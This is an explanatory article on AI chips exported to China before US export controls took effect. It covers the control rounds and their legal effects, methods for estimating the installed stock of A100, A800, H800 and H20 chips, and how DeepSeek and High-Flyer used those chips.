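# AI Chips Exported Before Controls Took Effect

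## What the installed base is and which rules divide it

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the products. An accelerator performs thousands of these steps at once, while an ordinary processor performs only a few. The American company Nvidia dominates the market. It released the A100 in 2020 and the H100, which is about three times as fast, in 2022. Operators usually mount eight chips in a server and link hundreds or thousands of servers in a data center, so buyers care about how quickly a chip exchanges data with its memory and with other chips, as well as how quickly it calculates.

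Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China and, gradually, to other countries. Buyers kept the chips that had lawfully arrived before each restriction took effect, and these chips are called the pre-control stock. The term also covers chips sold legally between two rounds of restrictions and chips sold under a licence that the government later halted.

### Why governments control chips

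The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the export rules. Kendler (2022), the official who presented its first general chip rule to exporters, put military uses first in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*, saying that AI can speed up decisions, planning and logistics and can serve electronic warfare and signals intelligence. Kendler also cited facial-recognition surveillance and disinformation. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) spelled out the link to hardware: developers train advanced models on advanced chips, and those models can improve the design and use of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.

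Chips are also easier to control than software. Anyone who holds a trained model can copy it, but a chip is a physical object with a published speed, and only a handful of companies can make the best ones. When an exporter asked how the 2022 rule defined AI, Kendler replied that the controls rest on the chip's technical parameters, not on any definition of AI. That makes the rule easier to apply at a border, but it also means the rule treats a hospital's chip and a weapons laboratory's chip the same way.

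Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred Chinese competitors, as Burke and Benson record in a timeline for the hardware outlet Gamers Nexus.

### Stock and flow

The installed base is the number of chips physically present in a place at a given time. Sales are a flow, which companies report by the quarter or year. Each year, the installed base grows by the number of chips that arrive and shrinks by the number that fail or are retired. The share of working chips lost each year is the attrition rate.

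*base this year = (1 − attrition rate) × base last year + arrivals this year*

An export ban affects only new arrivals. Suppose a country buys 100,000 chips a year for three years and loses 5 percent of its stock annually, an illustrative rate. It ends the third year with about 285,000 chips. If a complete ban then takes effect, the installed base shrinks by only 5 percent in the first year, and about 221,000 chips are still running after five years.

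Published estimates often fail to separate the two quantities. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a tally by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up chips sold over several years without deducting those that have burned out. The total is a sum of past flows, and including the burned-out chips makes it overstate the installed base.

A control round is a change in US rules that newly restricts some chips or destinations. The chips sold to one destination between two rounds form a cohort. Cohorts matter because the chips in each one tend to be the same few models, bought by the same kinds of customer under the same legal terms.

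### Two measures of a chip

US rules set their thresholds in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 4,992.

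To add up different chip models, analysts use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of an H100. For the A100 that is 624 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.32. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, specifies dense operations, which excludes the higher speeds manufacturers advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

Both figures describe a theoretical peak, and neither accounts for memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, counts as only 0.15 H100e, but ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 at inference (running a finished model for users) because it moves data to and from memory quickly. A stock of mostly H20s can therefore serve more users than its H100e total suggests.

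### The control rounds

The table lists the main decisions since 2022. Two of them, in mid-2025 and January 2026, relaxed the government's treatment of licence applications. They are not control rounds, but the table includes them because they created new periods in which chips could be sold lawfully.

| Date | Decision | Chips | Destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Letters to Nvidia and its rival AMD impose a licence requirement | A100, H100 and systems containing them; AMD's MI250 series | China, including Hong Kong, and Russia |
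| October 2022 | General rule, announced on the 7th; chip controls in force on the 21st | Chips above both a speed and a link-speed threshold, such as the A100 and H100 | China, including Hong Kong; Macau from January 2023 |
| October 2023 | Revised rule drops the link-speed test | A800, H800 and L40S, along with the A100 and H100 | China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries; further countries, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam |
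| April 2025 | New licence requirement, which Nvidia discloses on the 15th | H20, AMD's MI308 and equivalents | China |
| July–August 2025 | Reversal: the government promises licences and seeks 15 percent of the revenue | H20 and MI308 | China |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces a presumption of denial | H200, AMD's MI325X and less advanced chips | China and Macau |
| November 2026 | New destination controls and a control on data centers that rent out computing power | Advanced chips on the US control list, such as the A100 and H100 | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil; data centers anywhere that serve Chinese companies on a large scale |

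The threshold in force at the time shaped each cohort of chips. The October 2022 rule caught a chip only if it passed 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which equals a TPP of 4,800, and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 was just above the speed threshold. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but kept nearly all the calculating speed. When BIS removed the link test a year later, Nvidia cut calculating speed instead. The resulting chip, the H20, has a TPP of only about 2,400 but fast memory. The April 2025 requirement then covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link bandwidth.

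The table simplifies the cut-off dates. BIS imposed the August 2022 requirement by letter, which binds only the company that receives it. Computer manufacturers that had received no letter asked whether they could keep shipping servers with the restricted chips to China. Kendler confirmed that 21 October 2022 was the last day they could do so without a licence. For roughly eight weeks, Nvidia needed a licence to sell an A100 to a Chinese customer, while a server maker that already had A100s could ship them to China in servers without one. In 2023, BIS set 17 November as the effective date of most of its revised rule, but in October the government brought the requirement forward for Nvidia's chips.

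The two relaxations kept the licence requirement but changed how officials would decide applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set two ceilings for case-by-case review, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more and faster memory, falls under both. The easing covers only exports from the United States. Applications to send China a chip that is already abroad, or to transfer a chip from one Chinese user to another, still face a presumption of denial.

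The table omits the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 because the rule never separated one set of chips from another. It would have capped chip exports to most of the world, but the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

### The legal position of chips already received

US export law regulates specific acts. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, which lists the general prohibitions, a person may deal in a covered item without a licence "unless the regulations affirmatively state such a requirement." The chip controls require a licence for three acts: export from the United States, reexport from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfer. The Bureau's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same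 foreign country.

If a Chinese cloud company lawfully bought 1,000 A100s in 2021 and keeps them in the same racks for the same work, it performs none of the three acts, and the later rules do not by themselves make its continued use of the chips unlawful. If it sells 200 of them to another Chinese company, it makes an in-country transfer and needs a licence, and BIS reviews applications for one under a presumption of denial. Sending chips to a subsidiary's data center in Malaysia would be a reexport, which also requires a licence because the rules apply to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.

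Age and resale do not remove the chips from US jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015) explains that an item of US origin stays subject to the regulations however many times it changes hands. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so US origin is often the wrong test. A separate provision, the foreign direct product rule, extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The bureau wrote a version of it for advanced chips in October 2022.

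Official statements support this reading indirectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) confirmed that a foreign person who had lawfully received technology or source code before the 2022 rule needed no new licence for it. The stated reason, that people retain what they have learned, does not apply to hardware. The agency's reply to companies that wanted more notice of new rules is better evidence. The agency said a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese users time to acquire chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Stockpiling would be a concern only if buyers could keep what they already had when the rule took effect.

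Owners' freedom to keep using old chips has limits. The definition of in-country transfer includes a change of end use, so an owner that keeps its chips but uses them for a different purpose may need a licence. The definition doesn't specify how different the purpose must be. Licence conditions also continue to apply after delivery, and BIS can issue a denial order against a particular company, which may forbid far more than exports.

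The November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies the change-of-use idea. It requires a licence when a data center abroad begins, after the original export, to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centers that already did so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one "or face future export restrictions." The stated threat applies to later shipments of chips, not to those already installed. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), calls the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

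### Smuggled, domestic and rented computing power

Pre-control stock is one part of the computing power available to a country under controls. It is a modest part for China, where lawful purchases from foreign companies make up about a sixth of the total. ChinaTalk estimates that total at 2.8 million H100e, with a wide margin of error. The rest is smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and capacity rented abroad, and each has a different legal status.

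US law treats a smuggled H100 differently from a lawfully imported H800, even if both do the same work in the same server hall. The Bureau of Industry and Security's tenth general prohibition forbids anyone to use, store, sell or service an item knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. Continued use of a smuggled chip can therefore be an offence under US law, though Epoch AI notes that selling such chips is legal within China. Lawful sales appear in company accounts, but researchers must infer the number of smuggled chips from indictments and press reports. The median estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025.

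Domestically made chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series, never crossed a US-controlled border as finished products, so they can't be divided into older and newer stock by export date. Some are still subject to American rules. Burke and Benson record that in May 2025 the US government announced restrictions on using several Ascend models.

Chinese developers use rented capacity over a network, while the chips stay in a data center in another country. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power in this way fell outside the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That position held until November 2026. A chip that reached Malaysia lawfully in 2024 and now serves a company in Beijing is part of both Malaysia's pre-control stock and China's rented capacity, so it should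 be counted only once.

Uncovered capacity is computing power that no reporting duty, licence condition, inspection or technical control effectively reaches. It is defined by present oversight, unlike the pre-control stock, which is defined by how and when a chip arrived. An A100 bought in 2021 and still with its first owner usually belongs to both. The buyer of an H200 sold under the January 2026 policy must screen remote users and keep out unauthorized ones, but if nobody checks, the capacity is still uncovered. The November 2026 rule's new licence requirement for data centers applies only to those that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s.

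## How the number of exported chips is estimated

Neither Nvidia nor any government has published a count of the AI chips sold to China. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but seldom gives unit numbers. Customs offices record trade under product codes, and World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* explains that these codes are too broad to separate AI accelerators from ordinary processors and personal computers. Licence files don't help much either, since most of the pre-control stock shipped when exporters needed no licence. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposed adding a notification requirement for AI chips to the export regulations.

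ChinaTalk hopes that the US government has a credible secret estimate. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used outside data from Epoch AI to chart Chinese computing capacity, and described the data as a lower bound because they covered only verified systems.

### Epoch AI's revenue model

ChinaTalk built its count of lawful sales largely on a public database, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's researchers divide revenue by price, one quarter and one chip model at a time:

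*chips shipped = computing revenue × share from that model ÷ average price*

The revenue figures come from Nvidia's accounts, which split the sales of its data center division into computing products and networking products such as cables and switches. According to Epoch AI, computing revenue rose from $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023 to $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Nvidia's fiscal years end in January, so fiscal 2025 covers roughly February 2024 to January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of this revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. Nvidia gave no explicit split between computing and networking for 2022, so Epoch AI put computing at 75 percent of the division's sales.

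Estimating each chip model's share of revenue takes more judgement. Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by model, so Epoch AI infers the shares from what the company tells investors. It attributes about 80 percent of computing revenue in 2023 and 2024 to the H100 and H200, about 20 percent until late 2023 to the A800 and H800 combined, and about 13 percent from February 2024 to April 2025 to the H20. Epoch AI sets the share of the L40, a cheaper data center chip, at zero because it found little information about L40 sales. Any revenue from L40s is therefore counted as additional H100s.

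Prices come from press reports and analysts. Epoch AI uses $10,000 to $15,000 for the A100 and A800, and $25,000 to $35,000 for the H800. For the H20, it uses $10,000 to $15,000 in 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025. Reuters reported $12,000 to $15,000 a card in February 2024, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions* later relayed that Nvidia had cut the price because supply was abundant and Huawei's competing chip was slightly faster. Nvidia also sells some of its chips inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip, so Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for this.

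The final division gives a range of answers because the price and some other inputs are uncertain. A computer picks a value for each at random from its range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch AI reports the median result and a 90 percent interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of results. For October to December 2024, it estimates 325,386 H20s, with an interval of 251,072 to 424,357. Most of its intervals are about this wide, extending roughly a factor of 1.5 above and below the median. Unrounded figures are easier to add up, but the estimates aren't accurate to the last chip.

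### The H20 calculation

Nvidia sold the H20 to China during fiscal 2025 and the quarter that followed. The whole estimate fits in a few lines:

- Fiscal 2025: 13 percent of $102.3 billion is $13.3 billion.
- February to April 2025: $4.6 billion of H20 sales.
- Total revenue: $17.9 billion, or roughly $18 billion.
- Chips: $18 billion ÷ $12,000 = 1.5 million.
- Computing power: an H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second against 1,979 trillion for an H100, a ratio of 0.1496, and 1.5 million × 0.1496 is about 224,000 H100e.

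The $12,000 is close to the geometric mean of $10,000 and $15,000, which is the square root of their product. Epoch AI's seven quarterly rows for the H20 add up to 1,495,352 chips and 223,658 H100e, almost exactly the result of the short calculation. With the revenue fixed at $18 billion, the price alone moves the answer a long way:

| Average price | H20 chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.80 million | 269,000 |
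| $12,000 | 1.50 million | 224,000 |
| $13,000 | 1.38 million | 207,000 |
| $15,000 | 1.20 million | 179,000 |

This spread matches Epoch AI's simulation. The lower bounds of its seven quarterly intervals add up to 1.18 million chips and the upper bounds to 1.89 million. Adding the bounds is reasonable here because an analyst who has the H20's price wrong in one quarter probably has it wrong in all of them. Normally, adding bounds exaggerates the uncertainty, because a high guess in one quarter tends to offset a low guess in another.

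The fiscal 2025 estimate has a less obvious weakness, because it relies on China's 13 percent share of Nvidia's revenue rather than a published figure for H20 sales. Each percentage point is worth about $1 billion, or 85,000 chips at $12,000 each. If part of the revenue from China came from other products, the H20 count is too high. The estimate for the quarter to April 2025 is firmer because there is a figure for H20 sales.

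Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts estimated 2024 H20 shipments at about one million chips, worth more than $12 billion. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 total about 963,000. The two figures are close but not fully independent, because Epoch AI used the Reuters report when it chose its price range.

### ChinaTalk's count of lawful sales

In April 2026, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk used these data to add up everything China had bought legally from Nvidia and AMD.

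| Chip | Period of sale | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to 2022 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| AMD MI250X | up to 2022 | about 3,000 | 582 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,423 | 116,423 |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
| AMD MI308X | up to April 2025 | 32,500 | 21,523 |
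| Total | | about 1.97 million | about 460,000 |

ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent interval of 395,000 to 570,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for the total. H20s make up three quarters of the chips but just under half of the computing power, while H800s make up 6 percent of the chips but a quarter of the computing power. Computing power doesn't account for the H20's fast memory.

ChinaTalk considers its A100 and MI250X estimates the least certain. Nvidia sold the same A100 worldwide, so the number sold to China depends on an assumed share of sales. Epoch AI assumes 10 to 20 percent before the 2022 controls. Its database begins in 2022, two years after the chip's release, and lists about 589,000 A100s worldwide for the first three quarters of that year, which would put China's portion at 59,000 to 118,000. The rest of ChinaTalk's 198,000 must come from 2020 and 2021 or from a larger Chinese share.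 Epoch AI estimates that China has lawfully bought 400,000 H100e of Nvidia computing power since 2022, while ChinaTalk's Nvidia estimates add up to about 441,000. Replacing ChinaTalk's A100 estimate with 15 percent of those 2022 sales closes nearly all of that gap.

The A800 and H800 rows are better supported because Nvidia designed both chips for China. But Nvidia has apparently never published its revenue from either. Epoch AI started from China's share of data center sales, about 19 percent at the time, and divided that revenue between the two chips. An error in that division would distort the estimated number of chips much more than their total computing power. Moving $1 billion from H800s at $30,000 each to A800s at $12,000 each would remove 33,000 H800s and add 83,000 A800s, but total computing power would fall by only about 7,000 H100e.

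The MI308X row also looks wrong, for a different reason. ChinaTalk's figures count each chip as 0.66 H100e, which corresponds to a TPP of about 10,500. But AMD made the MI308X to comply with the October 2023 rule, which restricted chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. A compliant chip could count for at most 0.30 H100e, which would bring the row below 10,000 H100e. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether AMD ever shipped the chip in large volumes. The error is small relative to the total of 460,000.

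ChinaTalk attributes most of the width of its interval to the A100. The assumed price of the H20 also contributes, since lowering it from $15,000 to $10,000 adds 90,000 H100e to the total.

All these figures describe who bought the chips. Epoch AI defines its "China" category as sales to companies based in China and does not track where the chips are, although most are probably in the country. The category also includes about 42,000 H20s that Nvidia sold for about $500 million to a customer outside China. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server manufacturer, so a chip can appear in the data weeks or months before anyone switches it on.

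### Comparison with Nvidia's own totals

In late 2025, Jensen Huang disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million chips from the newer Blackwell generation outside China through October. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period, which is about 8 percent too high for Hopper and 15 percent too low for Blackwell. The two errors nearly cancel in the total.

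The Hopper result is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it seems. According to its change log, Epoch AI found a programming error in January 2026 that had made the model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. The corrected model estimated more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had disclosed, so the researchers raised their price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to its old level. That adjustment made it almost certain that the Hopper count would be near 4 million. The log lists no similar adjustment for Blackwell, so an error of 15 percent is probably a better guide to the model's accuracy.

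Huang also gave Hopper revenue as $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip. Epoch AI's method assigns Hopper about $126 billion. Rounding may explain part of the difference, and revenue from servers, L40s or software may explain more. The same problem could affect the estimates for Chinese chips, since counting money spent on other products would overstate the number of chips sold. Huang's totals show that dividing revenue by price works tolerably well for Nvidia as a whole, but they leave out China, so they can't confirm the 13 percent share for the H20 or the 10 to 20 percent for the A100.

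### The gap with IDC's count

The market research firm IDC (International Data Corporation) counts shipments within China. It counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards in 2025, according to figures that Reuters obtained and that Tom's Hardware reproduces in *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Epoch AI's figure for that year is about 533,000 H20s, nearly 1.7 million fewer.

The two sources agree closely on Chinese manufacturers. IDC counts 812,000 Huawei chips, and Epoch AI estimates about 800,000. For Cambricon, a smaller Beijing chip designer, the figures are 116,000 and 110,000. A general difference in counting methods would probably have affected these figures too. The sources disagree only on American chips, including AMD's. IDC counts 160,000 AMD cards in 2025, while ChinaTalk's figure is 32,500 MI308Xs for the whole period.

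The missing Nvidia cards are unlikely to be H20s that Chinese companies bought openly. At $12,000 each, they would have cost $20 billion, more than Nvidia's estimated revenue from the H20 over the whole time it was sold. They are more likely to be cheaper products, or chips that reached China through other channels.

IDC may count products that Epoch AI leaves out. Epoch AI tracks only the leading data center chips and omits the L40 and Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards, some of which can do small-scale AI work. It also doesn't list the RTX Pro 6000D. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes that chip as another downgraded Nvidia product and says Chinese regulators banned its purchase along with that of the H20.

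Smuggled chips could fill part of the gap if IDC counts them. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The number of chips is probably lower, because smugglers prefer the H100 and faster chips, and a B200, one of the Blackwell models, counts as about 2.5 H100e. Even if every smuggled chip were an H100 that arrived in 2025, the median would cover only about 40 percent of the gap. Some of the rest may be H20s that Nvidia delivered to server makers in late 2024 and that reached Chinese buyers in 2025.

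Cheaper cards therefore probably explain more of the difference than smuggling does, although IDC's published totals are not enough to confirm this. If they do, ChinaTalk's table leaves out many lawfully sold Nvidia cards but a much smaller share of the computing power.

### Estimates that do not start from revenue

Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, estimated China's computing power from its chips' workload. Corvino estimated that inference requires 237,000 H100e running around the clock, and assumed that chips serving users are busy 55 percent of the time, which implies about 431,000 H100e. Adding 128,000 for training brought the total to roughly 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20 percent of the chips China has bought are working at any moment, and arrived at 2.8 million H100e, the same as Zakaria's overall total.

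The match is weak evidence that either number is accurate. Corvino's result would be 5.6 million if the 20 percent were changed to 10 percent, and 1.9 million if it were changed to 30 percent. The last step also appears to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips. The total covers chips from every source, so it could be right even if the 460,000 for lawful purchases were badly wrong.

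Researchers can also estimate the number from customs records. In October 2026 Epoch AI introduced a database of chip imports, listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, that combines customs data with domestic production. By its estimate, China accounts for about 10 percent of the computing power added worldwide since 2022, including chips China makes itself. Customs records don't depend on Nvidia's prices or comments to investors, but different countries' records can disagree. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. Estimates of chip exports can therefore depend heavily on which country's records are used.

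The A800, H800 and H20 figures in ChinaTalk's table match Epoch AI's run of 28 January 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a newer version of the sales database, dated 24 November 2026. Adding new quarters of sales cannot increase the estimate for chips that are no longer sold, but revising a price or revenue share would change it.

Like ChinaTalk's tally, Epoch AI's database does not subtract dead chips. Epoch AI reasons that retirements hardly affect the world total because sales are growing so fast. That reasoning doesn't hold for a group to which no new chips are being added, such as the A100s that China bought before the 2022 controls.

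## A100, A800 and H800 chips sold to China before October 2023

By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies lawfully bought about 435,000 A100s, A800s and H800s between 2020 and October 2023, with the combined computing power of about 217,000 H100s. The H800s make up about a quarter of the chips but more than half of the computing power. An H800 calculates more than six times as fast as the H20, which replaced it in China.

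### Specifications and the October 2022 thresholds

Nvidia made the A800 from the A100, and the H800 from the H100, mainly by slowing NVLink, the connection through which chips in the same server exchange data.

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 989 |
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 624 | 624 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
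| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | about 15,800 | about 15,800 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 2,039 | 2,039 | about 3,300 | about 3,300 |
| NVLink speed (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| 64-bit operations per second, plug-in card (trillions) | 9.7 | 9.7 | 24 | 0.8 |

The figures in the A100 column come from Nvidia's datasheet, and those in the A800 column come from Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide for server buyers. The H100's speed and memory figures come from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists only two differences between the H100 and the H800, in link speed and 64-bit arithmetic.

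The 64-bit figures hardly matter for AI, because developers train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, but many physical simulations need 64-bit numbers. The H800 card is 30 times slower than the H100 at 64-bit work and 12 times slower than the older A800. The 64-bit figures for the H100 and H800 come from the reseller Integral System. A laboratory simulating an explosion would do better with A800s, even though an AI developer would much prefer H800s.

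Nvidia sold these chips in two formats. One is a shared board on which NVLink connects each of eight chips to all the others. The other is a plug-in card for ordinary servers, where an NVLink bridge connects the cards only in pairs. The NVLink speeds in the table are for the shared board.

The October 2022 rule restricted only chips that met both a threshold for calculation speed and a link threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. The A800 exceeds the speed threshold by 4 percent and the H800 reaches more than three times that threshold, but both fall well short of the link threshold. The rule therefore blocked the A100 but allowed Nvidia to sell China the H800, which is three times as fast.

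### The effect of slower links on training

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the most detailed account of the drawbacks of the slower links. It describes how DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, trained its V3 language model on 2,048 H800s.

No single chip can hold a model of this size, so engineers divide it among many. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each multiplication and must combine their partial results before the next step, which requires a lot of communication. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next group, which requires much less. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek explain that the company avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's limited NVLink speed makes it inefficient.

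V3's mixture-of-experts design created another kind of traffic. Most of the model's layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and each token, a word or part of a word, goes to eight of them and to one more that handles every token. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, for any one token. This reduces the arithmetic, but DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly have to travel between chips. The technical report puts the ratio of computation to communication at about one to one, so chips that did one after the other would have been idle roughly half the time.

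DeepSeek's engineers hid most of this delay by having each chip compute on one batch of text while it exchanged data for another. They also reduced traffic by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the network only once for each server, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips inside. These methods took computing power as well as engineers' time, because 20 of the H800's 132 processing units, about 15 percent, handled communication during training.

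The export rule caused only part of that overhead. NVLink's 400 gigabytes per second counts both directions, so an H800 can send 200, of which DeepSeek achieved about 160. Data for another server goes through a separate network card, which carries 50 gigabytes per second, or about 40 in practice. Even after Nvidia's cut, NVLink was four times as fast as the network between servers, and H100s with the same network cards would have faced the same bottleneck. DeepSeek fitted each server with eight of these cards, one per chip, to compensate for the slower NVLink. The chip thresholds applied to the chips' own links, so a buyer could make up some of the loss with ordinary networking equipment.

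The chips' average speed in training suggests that the remaining penalty was modest. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token. That comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations for the 14.8 trillion tokens in the main training stage. The stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each H800 averaged about 386 trillion operations per second. This is 39 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak or 20 percent of its 8-bit peak, and the 8-bit figure is fairer because DeepSeek did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers.

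*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek V3's 2.788 million H800-hours with the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model that performed no better. Most of this elevenfold difference comes from the models' designs. Llama needs 2,448 billion operations per token, nearly ten times as many as V3, and both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's H800s did slightly more arithmetic per hour than Meta's H100s, though they had the advantage of using 8-bit numbers.

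*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that export controls cannot completely prevent a country from developing models close to the frontier. But DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the controls allowed Nvidia to sell to China until October 2023. V3 is therefore better evidence about the controls' threshold for chip-to-chip bandwidth than about export controls in general.

### Orders and prices before the window closed

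The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, and $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. ChinaTalk estimates that Nvidia sold 121,000 A800s to China in total. If both figures are right, the four companies took more than four fifths of them.

The orders for 2024 were less successful. The October 2023 rule took effect before those deliveries were due, so Nvidia needed a licence to export any chips it had not shipped early, even though buyers had ordered them in advance.

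The A800s in this order cost $10,000 each, about the same as A100s. Reuters reported a price of 2 million yuan, or about $280,000, for a server with eight H800s, according to Epoch AI, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put a comparable H100 server at $270,000. Resellers asked between $35,000 and $69,000 for a single H800, though Epoch AI doubts that many buyers paid the highest prices. Chinese customers thus got no visible discount for the slower links. Their willingness to pay full price doesn't prove that the links were unimportant to them, because demand for AI chips far exceeded supply in 2023.

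China's purchases of A800s and H800s come to roughly $5 billion, including about $3.5 billion for H800s, assuming prices of $12,000 per A800 and $30,000 per H800. Both prices are near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges.

Company publications identify some H800 buyers. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024) mentions that Alibaba designed its own network for training language models on H800s. It also cites a ByteDance cluster of more than 10,000 chips but doesn't specify the chip model. Nobody has published a full list of buyers, and the best-documented owner is a much smaller company than either.

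### High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade, set up DeepSeek in 2023. In 2021, before the United States restricted A100 exports to China, High-Flyer built Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of about 10,000 A100s in some 1,250 servers. The cluster held about 5 percent of the A100s that China is thought to have bought.

An and colleagues report that High-Flyer chose the cheaper plug-in cards for the cluster, with 40 gigabytes of memory each, and at first installed no NVLink. Each server had one network card for its eight chips, while Nvidia's A100 server, the DGX, had nine. At the time the company mostly trained models with fewer than a billion parameters, which did not need faster connections.

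| | Fire-Flyer 2 | Nvidia DGX design |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed measured per chip (trillion operations per second) | 220 | 263 |
| Relative price of a server | 60 | 100 |
| Power per server (watts) | 2,500 | 4,200 |
| Network switches for the cluster | 122 | 1,320 |
| Relative cost of the cluster with its network | 11,600 | 23,000 |

High-Flyer got more than 80 percent of the speed for about half the cost. The cluster drew just over 3 megawatts. To make up for the missing links, High-Flyer's engineers wrote software that copies the chips' results into the server's main memory, adds them up there and sends the sum to other servers. In tests on up to 1,440 chips, the software moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's standard software.

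A Chinese buyer that was free to choose fast links between its chips left them out to save money, a year before the US government decided that slower links would make a chip acceptable for export. The buyer partly reversed that choice when DeepSeek began to train large language models and the engineers added NVLink bridges, which connect pairs of chips at 600 gigabytes per second and make tensor parallelism between them practical.

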